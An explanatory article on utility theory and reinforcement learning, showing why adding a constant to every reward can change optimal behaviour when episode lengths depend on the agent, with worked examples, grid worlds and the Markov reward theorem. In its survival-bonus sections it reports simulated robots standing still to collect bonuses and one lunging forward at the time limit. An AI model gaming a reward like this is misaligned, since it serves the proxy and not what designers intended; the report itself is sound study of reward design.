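# When adding a constant to rewards changes behaviour: utility, termination and variable lifetimes

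## What does it mean that utility has no natural zero?

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, adding the same number to every utility changes no choice. But in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by collecting numerical rewards, adding the same number to every reward can reverse which behaviour is best. For example, an agent that did well by finishing its task quickly might now do better by delaying.

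Utility and reward are different quantities, and the difference shows up in what zero means on each scale. The theories behind them both rank courses of action by expected value, which you calculate by multiplying the number for each possible result by that result's probability and adding up the products. Economists and philosophers use expected utility to work out which sets of preferences are consistent, while engineers use reward to tell a robot or a game-playing program what they want from it.

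### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that utilities can be derived from preferences instead of assumed. They began with an agent that compares gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1, and an outcome that is certain is a gamble with only one entry. Their theorem assumes four axioms about these comparisons.

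The axiom of completeness is that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with no view on how they compare violates the axiom. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson question whether a rational agent must be able to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

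Transitivity is the rule that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is the money pump argument. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, and will then pay a little to swap C back for A, ends up with A again but has lost the payment.

Under continuity, if outcome B is better than A but worse than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This can hold even when A is a person's own death, B is no change and C is a gain of ten dollars. Many people think no chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small chance of death.

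Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third outcome, at the same probability, does not change which one the agent prefers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that have the same weighting. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. An agent that prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever weighting the coins share.

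Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain money. If the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets is then removed from both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. This violates independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice and so should not affect which option people prefer. Philosophers still disagree about whether this pattern, called the Allais paradox after the economist Maurice Allais, shows a mistake in the choices or in the axiom. An agent with these preferences has no expected utility function, so the question of its zero does not arise.

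For an agent that does satisfy all four axioms, the theorem has two parts. There is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. And this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that any other function u' that does the same job has the form

u' = au + b, with a greater than 0.

Conversely, an agent that ranks gambles by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms. In either case, the agent's preferences fit such a calculation, but the agent need not calculate anything.

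### Where the two free numbers come from

The freedom to choose a and b comes from how we construct a utility function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then find the gamble between those two that the agent considers exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 3/4.

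But nothing about the agent fixed the 0 and the 1. Someone else could start with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, and would then have to put Bangkok at 4, three quarters of the way up. The two scales are related by u' = 4u + 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the utility function is determined only up to a positive affine transformation because the two end values can be chosen freely.

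The general proof is short. Suppose u and v both represent the same agent, and let x be its best outcome and z its worst, with x strictly better. By continuity any outcome y is as good as a gamble with some probability p of x and 1 − p of z. Hence

u(y) = u(z) + p[u(x) − u(z)],
v(y) = v(z) + p[v(x) − v(z)].

Solving the upper equation for p and substituting the result into the lower one gives v(y) = au(y) + b, where a = [v(x) − v(z)] / [u(x) − u(z)] and b = v(z) − au(z). The agent's preferences determine p, but whoever drew up each scale chose its values for x and z. In the course notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) calls this property cardinal uniqueness and observes that if v is a positive affine transformation of u, then u is also one of v.

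### Why the constant drops out

Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 3 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and must choose between vanilla for certain and an even chance of chocolate or nothing. The table compares this utility function, u, with 2u + 10.

| | u | 2u + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Vanilla | 3 | 16 |
| Chocolate | 8 | 26 |
| Even chance of chocolate or nothing | 4 | 18 |

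The gamble beats vanilla by 4 to 3 on the old scale and by 18 to 16 on the new one. The same will happen with any pair of gambles over these outcomes. If outcome i has probability p(i), the new expected utility is

Σ p(i)[2u(i) + 10] = 2 Σ p(i)u(i) + 10 Σ p(i),

and since the probabilities sum to 1, the last term is 10 for every gamble. Each option receives the constant once, in full, and a number that every option receives cannot affect which one comes out on top. Doubling stretches the gaps between options without changing their order.

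The ice-cream figures come from a forum post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*. The puzzle adds 4 to the utilities of vanilla and chocolate, making them 7 and 12, and then values the even chance of chocolate at half of 12, which is 6. Vanilla now seems to win. Commenters pointed out that no ice cream is also an outcome, so its utility must rise from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 8 and still beats vanilla's 7. The choice appeared to flip only because the puzzle left out this outcome when adding the constant.

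Temperature scales can be shifted and rescaled in the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, and neither scale is more correct. It makes no sense to call a day at 20°C twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. In the ice cream example, going from nothing to chocolate is 8/3 as large an improvement as going from nothing to vanilla, on either utility scale. Another forum post, *Terminology suggestion*, proposes calling the unit "degrees utility" to stop people adding and multiplying utilities as if they were lengths. It concedes that the comparison is flawed, because temperature has an absolute zero, which was discovered after Celsius and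 Fahrenheit were already in use.

The four axioms do not give utility a natural zero. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson write that, from the axioms alone, "there is no such thing as the absolute utility of an option." They say one would have to add an argument that a rational agent's preferences should include some privileged option with utility zero. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful. Without such an argument, a utility of 0 does not imply indifference, emptiness or nonexistence, because the zero point is an arbitrary choice.

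### Decisions in sequence

So far the agent has chosen once and then received an outcome. Reinforcement learning studies agents that choose repeatedly, and it has its own terms for this.

At each step the agent is in some state, which describes everything about its situation that is relevant to what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, usually partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward r, a single number for that step. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it may include chance ("turn left with probability 0.7"). The agent's history is the sequence of everything it observes and does, from start to end.

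The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in its history. Often the designer makes later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With rewards of 4, 0 and 10, the return is 14 if γ is 1, and 4 + 0 + 2.5 = 6.5 if γ is 0.5.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If a policy earns 2 now and then leads, with equal chances, to a state worth 10 or a state worth 4, then with γ = 0.9 the present state is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have.

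Some interactions terminate, meaning that they reach a point after which the agent collects no reward. For example, a robot leaves a maze, or a pole balanced on a moving cart falls over. Stopping a simulation after a thousand steps to save computing time is not termination if the pole is still up, because the agent would have collected more reward. The agent's lifetime, T, is the number of steps before termination.

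It is mathematically convenient to treat interactions that end and those that don't in the same way. This is usually done by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters at termination and never leaves, and where it receives a reward of 0 at every step. An agent that earns 1, 1 and 1 and then terminates has the reward sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. Its undiscounted return is 3 whether we add up the first three terms or all of them, and with γ = 0.9 it is 2.71 either way. The absorbing state also assigns a value to having terminated, called the terminal value, which is 0 here and is on the same scale as the returns of agents that are still going.

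### Three kinds of length

Tasks differ in what determines T. In a fixed-length task, the rules set it. For example, an agent that gets exactly 100 pulls on a row of slot machines makes 100 pulls whichever machines it picks.

An endless task, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical plant, has no final time step T. Undiscounted returns can't always rank policies in such a task, because a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step then yields a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Another approach is to rank policies by their average reward per step.

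In a variable-length task, the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. A robot that knows its way through a maze gets out in a few steps, while one that wanders may take hundreds. The episode length T is therefore a random variable whose distribution depends on the policy.

Researchers commonly use the word "episodic" for any task that ends, which includes both the slot machines and the maze. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), for instance, warns that all rewards can be shifted by the same amount only in tasks without an end, because the shift changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks. This is true of the maze, but the slot machине rewards can be shifted without changing the problem.

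Whether a task has a variable length or never ends can also depend on how someone models it. Pole-balancing can be modelled as a variable-length task with a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. It can also be modelled as an endless task with a reward of −1 for each fall and 0 for every other step, where the cart starts again with the pole upright after each fall. If the endless version uses discounting, both models favour keeping the pole up as long as possible, despite their very different rewards.

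### One number for a history, one for each step

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies unchanged to agents of this kind if the outcomes are whole histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this setup, as do Bowling and colleagues. The agent has preferences over gambles whose prizes are complete histories, and if those preferences satisfy the four axioms, each history gets a utility. The theorem does not restrict how the utilities of different histories relate to one another, so two histories that differ only in their last step may have very different utilities. An agent may even want different things in the same state depending on how it got there, in which case it has to consider its entire past before each decision.

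A reward belongs to a single step. Bowling and colleagues show that rewards can always be constructed from utilities by defining the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step added, minus the utility of the history without it. If the utility is 0 before the first step, 5 after one step, 5 after two and 9 after three, the rewards are 5, 0 and 4. In general, a reward defined this way depends on everything that came before, whereas the rewards engineers write down normally depend only on the latest step. Guaranteeing that rewards of this simpler kind exist requires a further axiom. Either way, a history has one utility but a separate reward for each step, so a history of three hundred steps has three hundred rewards.

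## Why does a constant added to every reward change behaviour?

Adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour because the agent collects the constant at every step, and its choices may affect how many steps there are.

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A gives a reward of 3 in one step and then terminates the interaction. Option B gives a reward of 1 in each of four steps before terminating it. Without discounting, A returns 3 and B returns 4, so B is better. But if we subtract 0.5 from every reward, A returns 2.5 and B returns 4 × 0.5 = 2, so A is better.

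Adding a constant c to every reward gives A a return of 3 + c and B a return of 4 + 4c. The two returns are equal when c is −1/3, and A's is higher for any c below that. A positive c only widens B's lead, because it is added four times to B's return and once to A's.

Adding a number to the utility of each whole history, rather than to every reward, doesn't change how the histories rank. If the utilities of the two histories are 3 and 4, adding 10 makes them 13 and 14, and B's is still higher by 1.

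| | A | B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 4 | B |
| Add 10 to every reward | 13 | 44 | B |
| Subtract 10 from every reward | −7 | −36 | A |
| Add 10 to each history's utility | 13 | 14 | B |
| Subtract 10 from each history's utility | −7 | −6 | B |

In general, a history with T steps and a return of G has a return of G + cT after the shift. When chance plays a part, a policy's expected return rises by c times its expected lifetime. So if two policies have expected returns G₁ and G₂ and different expected lifetimes T₁ and T₂, they tie when

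c = −(G₁ − G₂) / (T₁ − T₂).

For B and A this is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or −1/3. A much smaller shift is enough when the lifetimes differ more. If B's total of 4 came as a hundred rewards of 0.04, subtracting just over 0.01 from every reward would make A the better option.

Adding a positive constant c to every reward can lengthen the best policy's expected lifetime or leave it unchanged, but can't shorten it. Let P be a best policy under the original rewards and Q a best policy after the addition. P's original return is at least as high as Q's. The addition raises each policy's return by c times its expected lifetime, and Q's new return is at least as high as P's. Adding these two inequalities cancels the original returns and shows that Q's expected lifetime is at least as long as P's. By the same argument, subtracting a positive constant can only shorten the best policy's expected lifetime or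 leave it unchanged.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) write in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to terminate as fast as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to put off termination. They studied this because some learning algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward. This helps the algorithms learn, but the risk of changing the best policy had limited them to tasks that never end.

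### Shifts with a discount factor

With discounting, the constant counts for less the later it arrives. Over T steps it adds up to

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The fraction multiplying c is the agent's discounted lifetime, in which the first step counts as 1, the second as γ, the third as γ² and so on. With γ = 0.9, a four-step life has a discounted lifetime of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439.

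Option B gives a reward of 1 at each step, so its return is also 3.439. Option A still returns 3. After a shift, A is worth 3 + c and B is worth 3.439 + 3.439c, so A has the higher return once c falls below about −0.18. This is a smaller subtraction than before because discounting has cut B's lead from 1 to 0.439, but the gap between the two lifetimes only from 3 to 2.439.

With a lower discount factor, the preference reverses at a positive constant instead of a negative one. When γ is 0.8, B returns only 2.952, so A is better before any constant is added, and B becomes better if we add more than about 0.025 to every reward.

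As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards 0, so in a life that never ends the shift is worth c/(1 − γ) in total. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* derives the same figure from the relation between the value of one step and the next. Suppose the shift raises the value of every action in every state by the same amount k. Taking an action now brings an extra c, and the next state is worth an extra k, discounted to γk. For the values to be consistent, k must equal c + γk, so k = c/(1 − γ). Because every action gains the same k, the best action does not change.

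This argument fails when an action ends the interaction, because there is no next state to bring an extra γk and the action gains only c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, ending now gains 1 and going on forever gains 10. The two gains would be equal only if the agent also received c at every step in the absorbing state.

The post gives an example of how a programmer can overlook this. A robot earns 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else, and the programmer subtracts 1 from every reward. Strictly, the robot should now also receive −1 at every step after it reaches the goal. If the programmer ends the episode at the goal, the robot never receives those penalties, so its task is no longer the one the programmer intended.

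In this case the slip is harmless when γ is below 1. If the robot reaches the goal in n steps, its return changes from γⁿ to (γⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is a positive affine transformation of the original. Under both, reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return. But a shift in the other direction can do harm. With γ = 0.9, adding more than 1/9 to every reward makes it best never to reach the goal. If the constant is 0.2, a robot one step from the goal gets 0.2 for that step and a discounted 1.08 at the goal, for a total of 1.28. If it stays away forever, it gets 2.

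### Which lifetimes have to match

If V is a policy's expected return and L is its expected discounted lifetime, adding a constant c to every reward changes its expected return to V + cL. When all the policies being compared have the same L, this adds the same amount to each return and leaves their order unchanged. But some value of c will reverse the order of any two policies with different L.

A particular shift may still be harmless when the condition fails. Adding 10 to the rewards of options A and B didn't change the choice, because the better option was also the longer one.

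With a discount factor below 1, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is preferred even if their average lifetimes are equal. For example, suppose one policy always lasts two steps and another lasts one or three with equal probability, so both last two steps on average. With γ = 0.9, the first has a discounted lifetime of 1.9, and the second has an expected discounted lifetime of (1 + 2.71)/2 = 1.855. Adding 100 to every reward therefore raises the first policy's expected discounted return by 4.5 more than the second's.

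Lifetimes may be random, though, as long as the agent's choices don't affect them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of death after each step, whatever the agent does. Its expected lifetime is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 steps, so without discounting, adding c to every reward adds 10c to the expected return of every policy. An endless life with γ = 0.9 gives the same figure, because the discount weights equal the probabilities of surviving to each step. This is why Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, says that a discount factor of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* likewise describes it as a 0.1 chance of leaving the game at any step.

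Now suppose that the agent can halve its risk of death by moving slowly. Moving fast earns 1 per step for an expected 10 steps, and moving slowly earns 0.4 per step for an expected 20. The expected returns are 10 and 8, so moving fast is better. Adding 0.5 to every reward changes the returns to 15 and 18. Because the agent's speed affects how long it survives, any constant above 0.2 makes moving slowly better.

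### A grid with two exits

The best-known illustration is a small grid world in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, the square directly below it is an exit worth −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

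Every square except the exits has the same reward, which we'll call the living reward. Rewards are not discounted. In the standard version the living reward is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps gets a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Russell and Norvig then change the living reward and work out the best policy again.

| Living reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go straight to the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
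| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and accept the risk of slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from the third square of the bottom row, to avoid passing the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the −1, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Six more policies are optimal for other ranges, according to the chapter.

Changing the living reward in this way is a constant shift, even though the exits keep their values of +1 and −1. The agent collects an exit's value at most once, so adding c to those values as well would add the same c to every history that ends. That wouldn't affect the choice between two policies that are sure to reach an exit.

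In the square just left of the −1 exit, the agent can be sure of not entering the exit only by pushing left into the wall until a slip carries it up or down. A slip happens one time in five, so this takes five attempts on average. At a living reward of −0.02, these attempts lower the total reward by 0.1, much less than the loss of 1 they avoid. At −0.5, they would lower it by 2.5, which is more than the difference between the two exits' rewards. Gao summarises the pattern as the policy becoming more conservative as conditions improve.

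*Exercise 17.7*, from the same textbook, asks students to find every threshold at which the best policy changes, and it hints that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the living reward. This follows from the formula for the shift. A policy's value plotted against the living reward is a straight line whose slope is the expected number of steps before the agent exits. The best policy at any living reward is the one with the highest line, so the thresholds are the points where a steeper line becomes the highest. As the living reward increases, the agent switches to policies that keep it in the grid for longer.

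The last threshold is at exactly 0 because there is no discounting. Any positive living reward adds up to infinity for an agent that never leaves, which is more than any exit is worth. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth only ten times the living reward, so the agent would still head for the +1 exit until the living reward passed 0.1.

### Termination and time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning algorithms often did not distinguish termination from a time limit on training runs, and that this could change what they learned.

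Sometimes a time limit is part of the task. *Making Complex Decisions* describes an agent in the third square of the bottom row with three steps left. It must go up, past the −1 exit, to have any chance of reaching the +1. With a hundred steps left, it has time to take the safe route to the left. The agent needs to know how much time remains because the best move depends on it.

Pardo and colleagues made the same point with a simpler game. The agent gets 0 for each step it stays put. It can also jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap where it gets −1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, and an agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot learn to do this. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy in this game, because the game lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does.

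In other cases the time limit exists only for the convenience of training. Programmers restart a simulated robot every few hundred steps so that it gets experience of many different situations, although they want it to keep walking for as long as possible. If the learning algorithm treats the restart as termination, it assumes that the robot would have earned nothing afterwards. Pardo and colleagues recommended adding an estimate of what the robot would have earned. If the run stops after n steps, the value of the starting state is then

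expected return over the n steps + γⁿ × expected value of the state where the run stopped.

The second term should be left out only if the interaction really terminated.

Suppose that training runs stop after two steps, when option B has yielded a total reward of 2 and has two more steps to come. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as termination values B at 2 and prefers option A, which yields 3. If it adds the 2 still to come, it correctly values B at 4. Treating the cut-off as termination also changes the effect of adding a constant c to every reward. The algorithm would compare 3 + c with 2 + 2c, so it would prefer B only if c were above 1, whereas B is better whenever c is above −1/3.

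Pardo and colleagues tested the correction in a grid where one goal gave a reward of 50, another gave 20, each move gave −1, and runs stopped after three steps. They compared three versions of the same learning algorithm. The standard version always headed for the closest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. The second version was given the remaining time. It went to the closest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy if the time limit is part of the task. The third version added the estimated value of the last state whenever time ran out. It learned to go to the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a limit.

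They found a similar difference with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. When the time limit was part of the task and the algorithm received the time remaining as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, since it had no future reward left to lose by falling. When they instead treated the limit as only an interruption, the robot learned from 200-step training runs to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

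### Time penalties and survival bonuses

Designers of training tasks often use the effect of a constant on purpose, giving an agent a negative reward at every step when they want it to finish quickly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, suggests −1 for every step that a robot spends in a maze. With no other rewards and no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the one that escapes in the fewest steps on average.

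This is easy to specify but can be hard to learn from, because every run that fails to reach the goal within the time limit gets the same score. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined such tasks, including one in which a robot has to swing a ball into a cup, and counted how often an untrained agent reached the goal in 20,000 steps under different time limits. The count varied substantially with the time limit, and the agents that reached the goal more often at the outset also performed better at the end of training. The paper concluded that the time limit should be a setting the learning system can adjust, not a fixed part of the problem.

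A designer who wants the agent to keep going adds a positive constant. Several standard tests in which simulated robots learn to walk include a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step until the robot falls over. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found that these bonuses could interfere with learning to walk.

Their simple algorithm made small random changes to the numbers that define a policy, tried out the changed policies, and moved towards the changes that earned more reward. They applied it to tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of tests. Four of these tasks had survival bonuses: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the human-shaped Humanoid. Humanoid's bonus was 5 per step and a run lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a Humanoid that stood still for a whole run would earn 5,000,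 minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

With the bonuses in place, the algorithm found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima, policies that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Learning to walk involves trying movements that at first lead to early falls, and a robot that falls early misses the bonus for all the remaining steps. They therefore subtracted the bonus from the rewards during training. They evaluated the finished policies on the original rewards, including the bonus, and the average score on Humanoid was more than 11,500.

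Standing still was never the best policy for Humanoid, with or without the bonus. A robot that walks for 1,000 steps and one that stands for 1,000 steps both collect 5,000 in bonuses, so the bonus doesn't affect which of the two is better. It does change how standing compares with falling. Suppose a robot lurches forward, earns 200 for its progress and falls after 100 steps. With the bonus it gets 700, far less than the 5,000 or so for standing still. Without the bonus it gets 200, while standing still gets slightly less than zero. Without the bonus, a search that proceeds by small improvements will therefore favour lurching forward over standing still, and may progress from there to walking.

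The bonus also makes scores harder to interpret. In Humanoid, a robot can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still, and more than that by falling forward at the end of the run. Mania and colleagues therefore argued that the success thresholds other researchers had used, 2,500 and 5,280, are poor evidence of walking, and they used 6,000 instead.

They suspected that the designers had added the bonuses to help a different kind of algorithm, whose policies choose actions partly at random and so keep the robot moving anyway. But such algorithms can also learn to stand still. When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper with one of them, without discounting and without information about the remaining time, the robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. The bonus was probably not the only cause, since the missing information about time had also made training unstable.

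Later versions of these tests kept the bonus. TorchWM's *MuJoCo*, the documentation of a software library, sets up the fourth version of Humanoid with a "healthy reward" of 5 per step, the same as in 2018. The run terminates if the robot's height leaves a healthy range of 1 to 2 metres. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a page for the successor to OpenAI Gym, describes the fifth version. Users can put their own robots into the fifth-version tests, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises setting the healthy range to suit the robot's height. For one four-legged robot, it uses 0.48 to 0.68 metres. The range helps determine when a life ends, and therefore how often the robot can collect the bonus.

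Newer software lets designers choose between rewarding survival and penalising failure. The robotics framework mjlab has one reward term that equals 1 at every step where the episode has not terminated, and another that equals 1 when it terminates for any reason other than a time limit. Its documentation suggests a positive weight for the first, as a survival bonus, and a negative weight for the second. With discounting, the two can have the same effect. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step ranks policies the same way as a single penalty of 100 for falling, because a robot that falls loses an endless stream of bonuses with a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

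Designers can also remove termination. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* converted several walking tests so that a fall subtracted 10 from the reward and returned the robot to its starting position, where it carried on collecting rewards. The study then used these endless versions to score both policies trained on them and policies trained on the original tests. The policies trained without termination fell more often but scored higher overall, because they earned higher rewards between falls.

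Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in these endless versions, but the learning algorithms still did poorly when the researchers did this. With γ = 0.99, a constant of 100 adds 10,000 to every value, and an algorithm has to estimate these large numbers accurately enough to detect the small differences between actions. Algorithms that subtracted a running estimate of the average reward largely avoided this problem and were not sensitive to the constant.

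## Does this contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem?

This change in behaviour does not contradict the theorem. The theorem lets us add the same number, b, to the utility of every history without changing preferences, but adding c to every reward adds cT to the utility of a history that lasts T steps. When histories have different lifetimes, the new utilities are generally not a positive affine transformation of the old ones, so they represent different preferences.

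One exception is a maze where every step has a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards. Adding 0.5 to every reward halves every return, which is a positive affine transformation.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's preferences between gambles even if it leaves the histories in the same order. Suppose three histories last 1, 2 and 4 steps and have returns of 2, 4 and 6. A gamble with equal chances of the shortest and longest histories has an expected return of 4, the same as the two-step history. If we add 1 to every reward, the returns become 3, 6 and 10. The order is the same, but the agent now prefers the gamble, because its expected return is 6.5 and the two-step history's is 6.

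Although we may add b to the utility of every history, this does not give us a similar freedom with rewards. Each reward is the difference between two utilities, so b cancels out. Utilities of 10, 15, 15 and 19 give the same rewards, 5, 0 and 4, as the earlier utilities of 0, 5, 5 and 9. The rewards along any history add up to its utility minus the utility of the empty history, the one with no steps. For the whole history here, that total is 9 in both cases.

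### A fifth axiom

Rewards constructed in this way aren't always Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues examined Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They worked out what must be true of an agent's preferences for Markov rewards to exist. Their Markov Reward Theorem adds one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

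The new axiom is about how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, which we can express through gambles. If an agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, it prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D.

Now let t·A stand for step t followed by history A. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by some number γ(t), from 0 to 1. Stated as gambles, the agent must be indifferent between

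t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B,

and

t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with the case where γ(t) is 1. The agent has an even chance of A or B, and step t comes before one of them. The agent must be indifferent to which one the step delays, even if it much prefers A to B. Suppose t is an hour in a queue, worth −1, while A is a concert worth 8 and B is a lecture worth 2. If the queue is for the concert, the agent has an even chance of 7 or 2. If it is for the lecture, the agent has an even chance of 8 or 1. Both gambles have an expected value of 4.5.

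According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the agent ranks gambles by expected u and

u(empty) = 0,
u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

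The agent's preferences determine the discount function, so it is not a separate choice. Utility is the plain sum of rewards if γ(t) is 1 for every step, and the usual discounted return if γ(t) is a constant below 1. A step with γ(t) = 0 makes everything after it irrelevant, so it can mark the end of an episode.

The reward function is unique up to a positive factor. We can double every reward, but we can't add a constant, and the proof shows why. Start with the utility functions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides, which differ in scale and in the constant b. Choose one that gives the empty history 0, and let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists of t alone. Applying the new axiom to any history h and the empty history gives

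u(t·h) + γ(t)u(empty) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(empty) is 0, this is the equation in the theorem. Fixing the utility of the empty history at 0 means we can no longer add a constant to u, but we can still rescale it.

The sign of a reward now has a meaning, unlike the sign of a utility. A step has a positive reward exactly when the agent prefers a life of that one step to the empty history. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm uses the agent's preferences among the empty history, each single step and each step taken twice to find the rewards. If a step is worth 2 when taken once and 3 when taken twice, its reward is 2 and its γ is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

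### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already obtained similar results from an axiom that is easier to interpret. They call it memorylessness. If two gambles about the future follow the same past, that past makes no difference to which one the agent prefers. They proved that an agent satisfying this and the four original axioms has a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

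where m(t) is a positive multiplier that may be greater than 1. Here too the empty history has utility 0 and r is unique up to a positive factor.

Memorylessness alone allows some odd preferences, such as preferring two worse options in sequence to two better ones. Suppose a traveller prefers the coast road to the motorway and an inn to a hostel. The coast road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, while the motorway has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The inn is worth 10 and the hostel 8. Then the coast road followed by the inn is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, but the motorway followed by the hostel is worth 1 + 1 × 8 = 9, so the traveller prefers the motorway and the hostel.

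Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom excludes this. Suppose two gambles each have a branch with the same probability and the same past. Replacing that past with another in both gambles must not change which one the agent prefers, even if their other branches also differ. Every multiplier must then be 1, so utility is the sum of rewards, and a history that is better in both halves is better overall.

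Bowling and colleagues proved that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when every γ(t) is 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The second equivalence needs a small correction when γ(t) is 0, because the agent is then indifferent to everything after that step, even where it would otherwise have preferences, and this violates memorylessness as first stated. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses a version of memorylessness that allows for terminal events, after which nothing matters to the agent.

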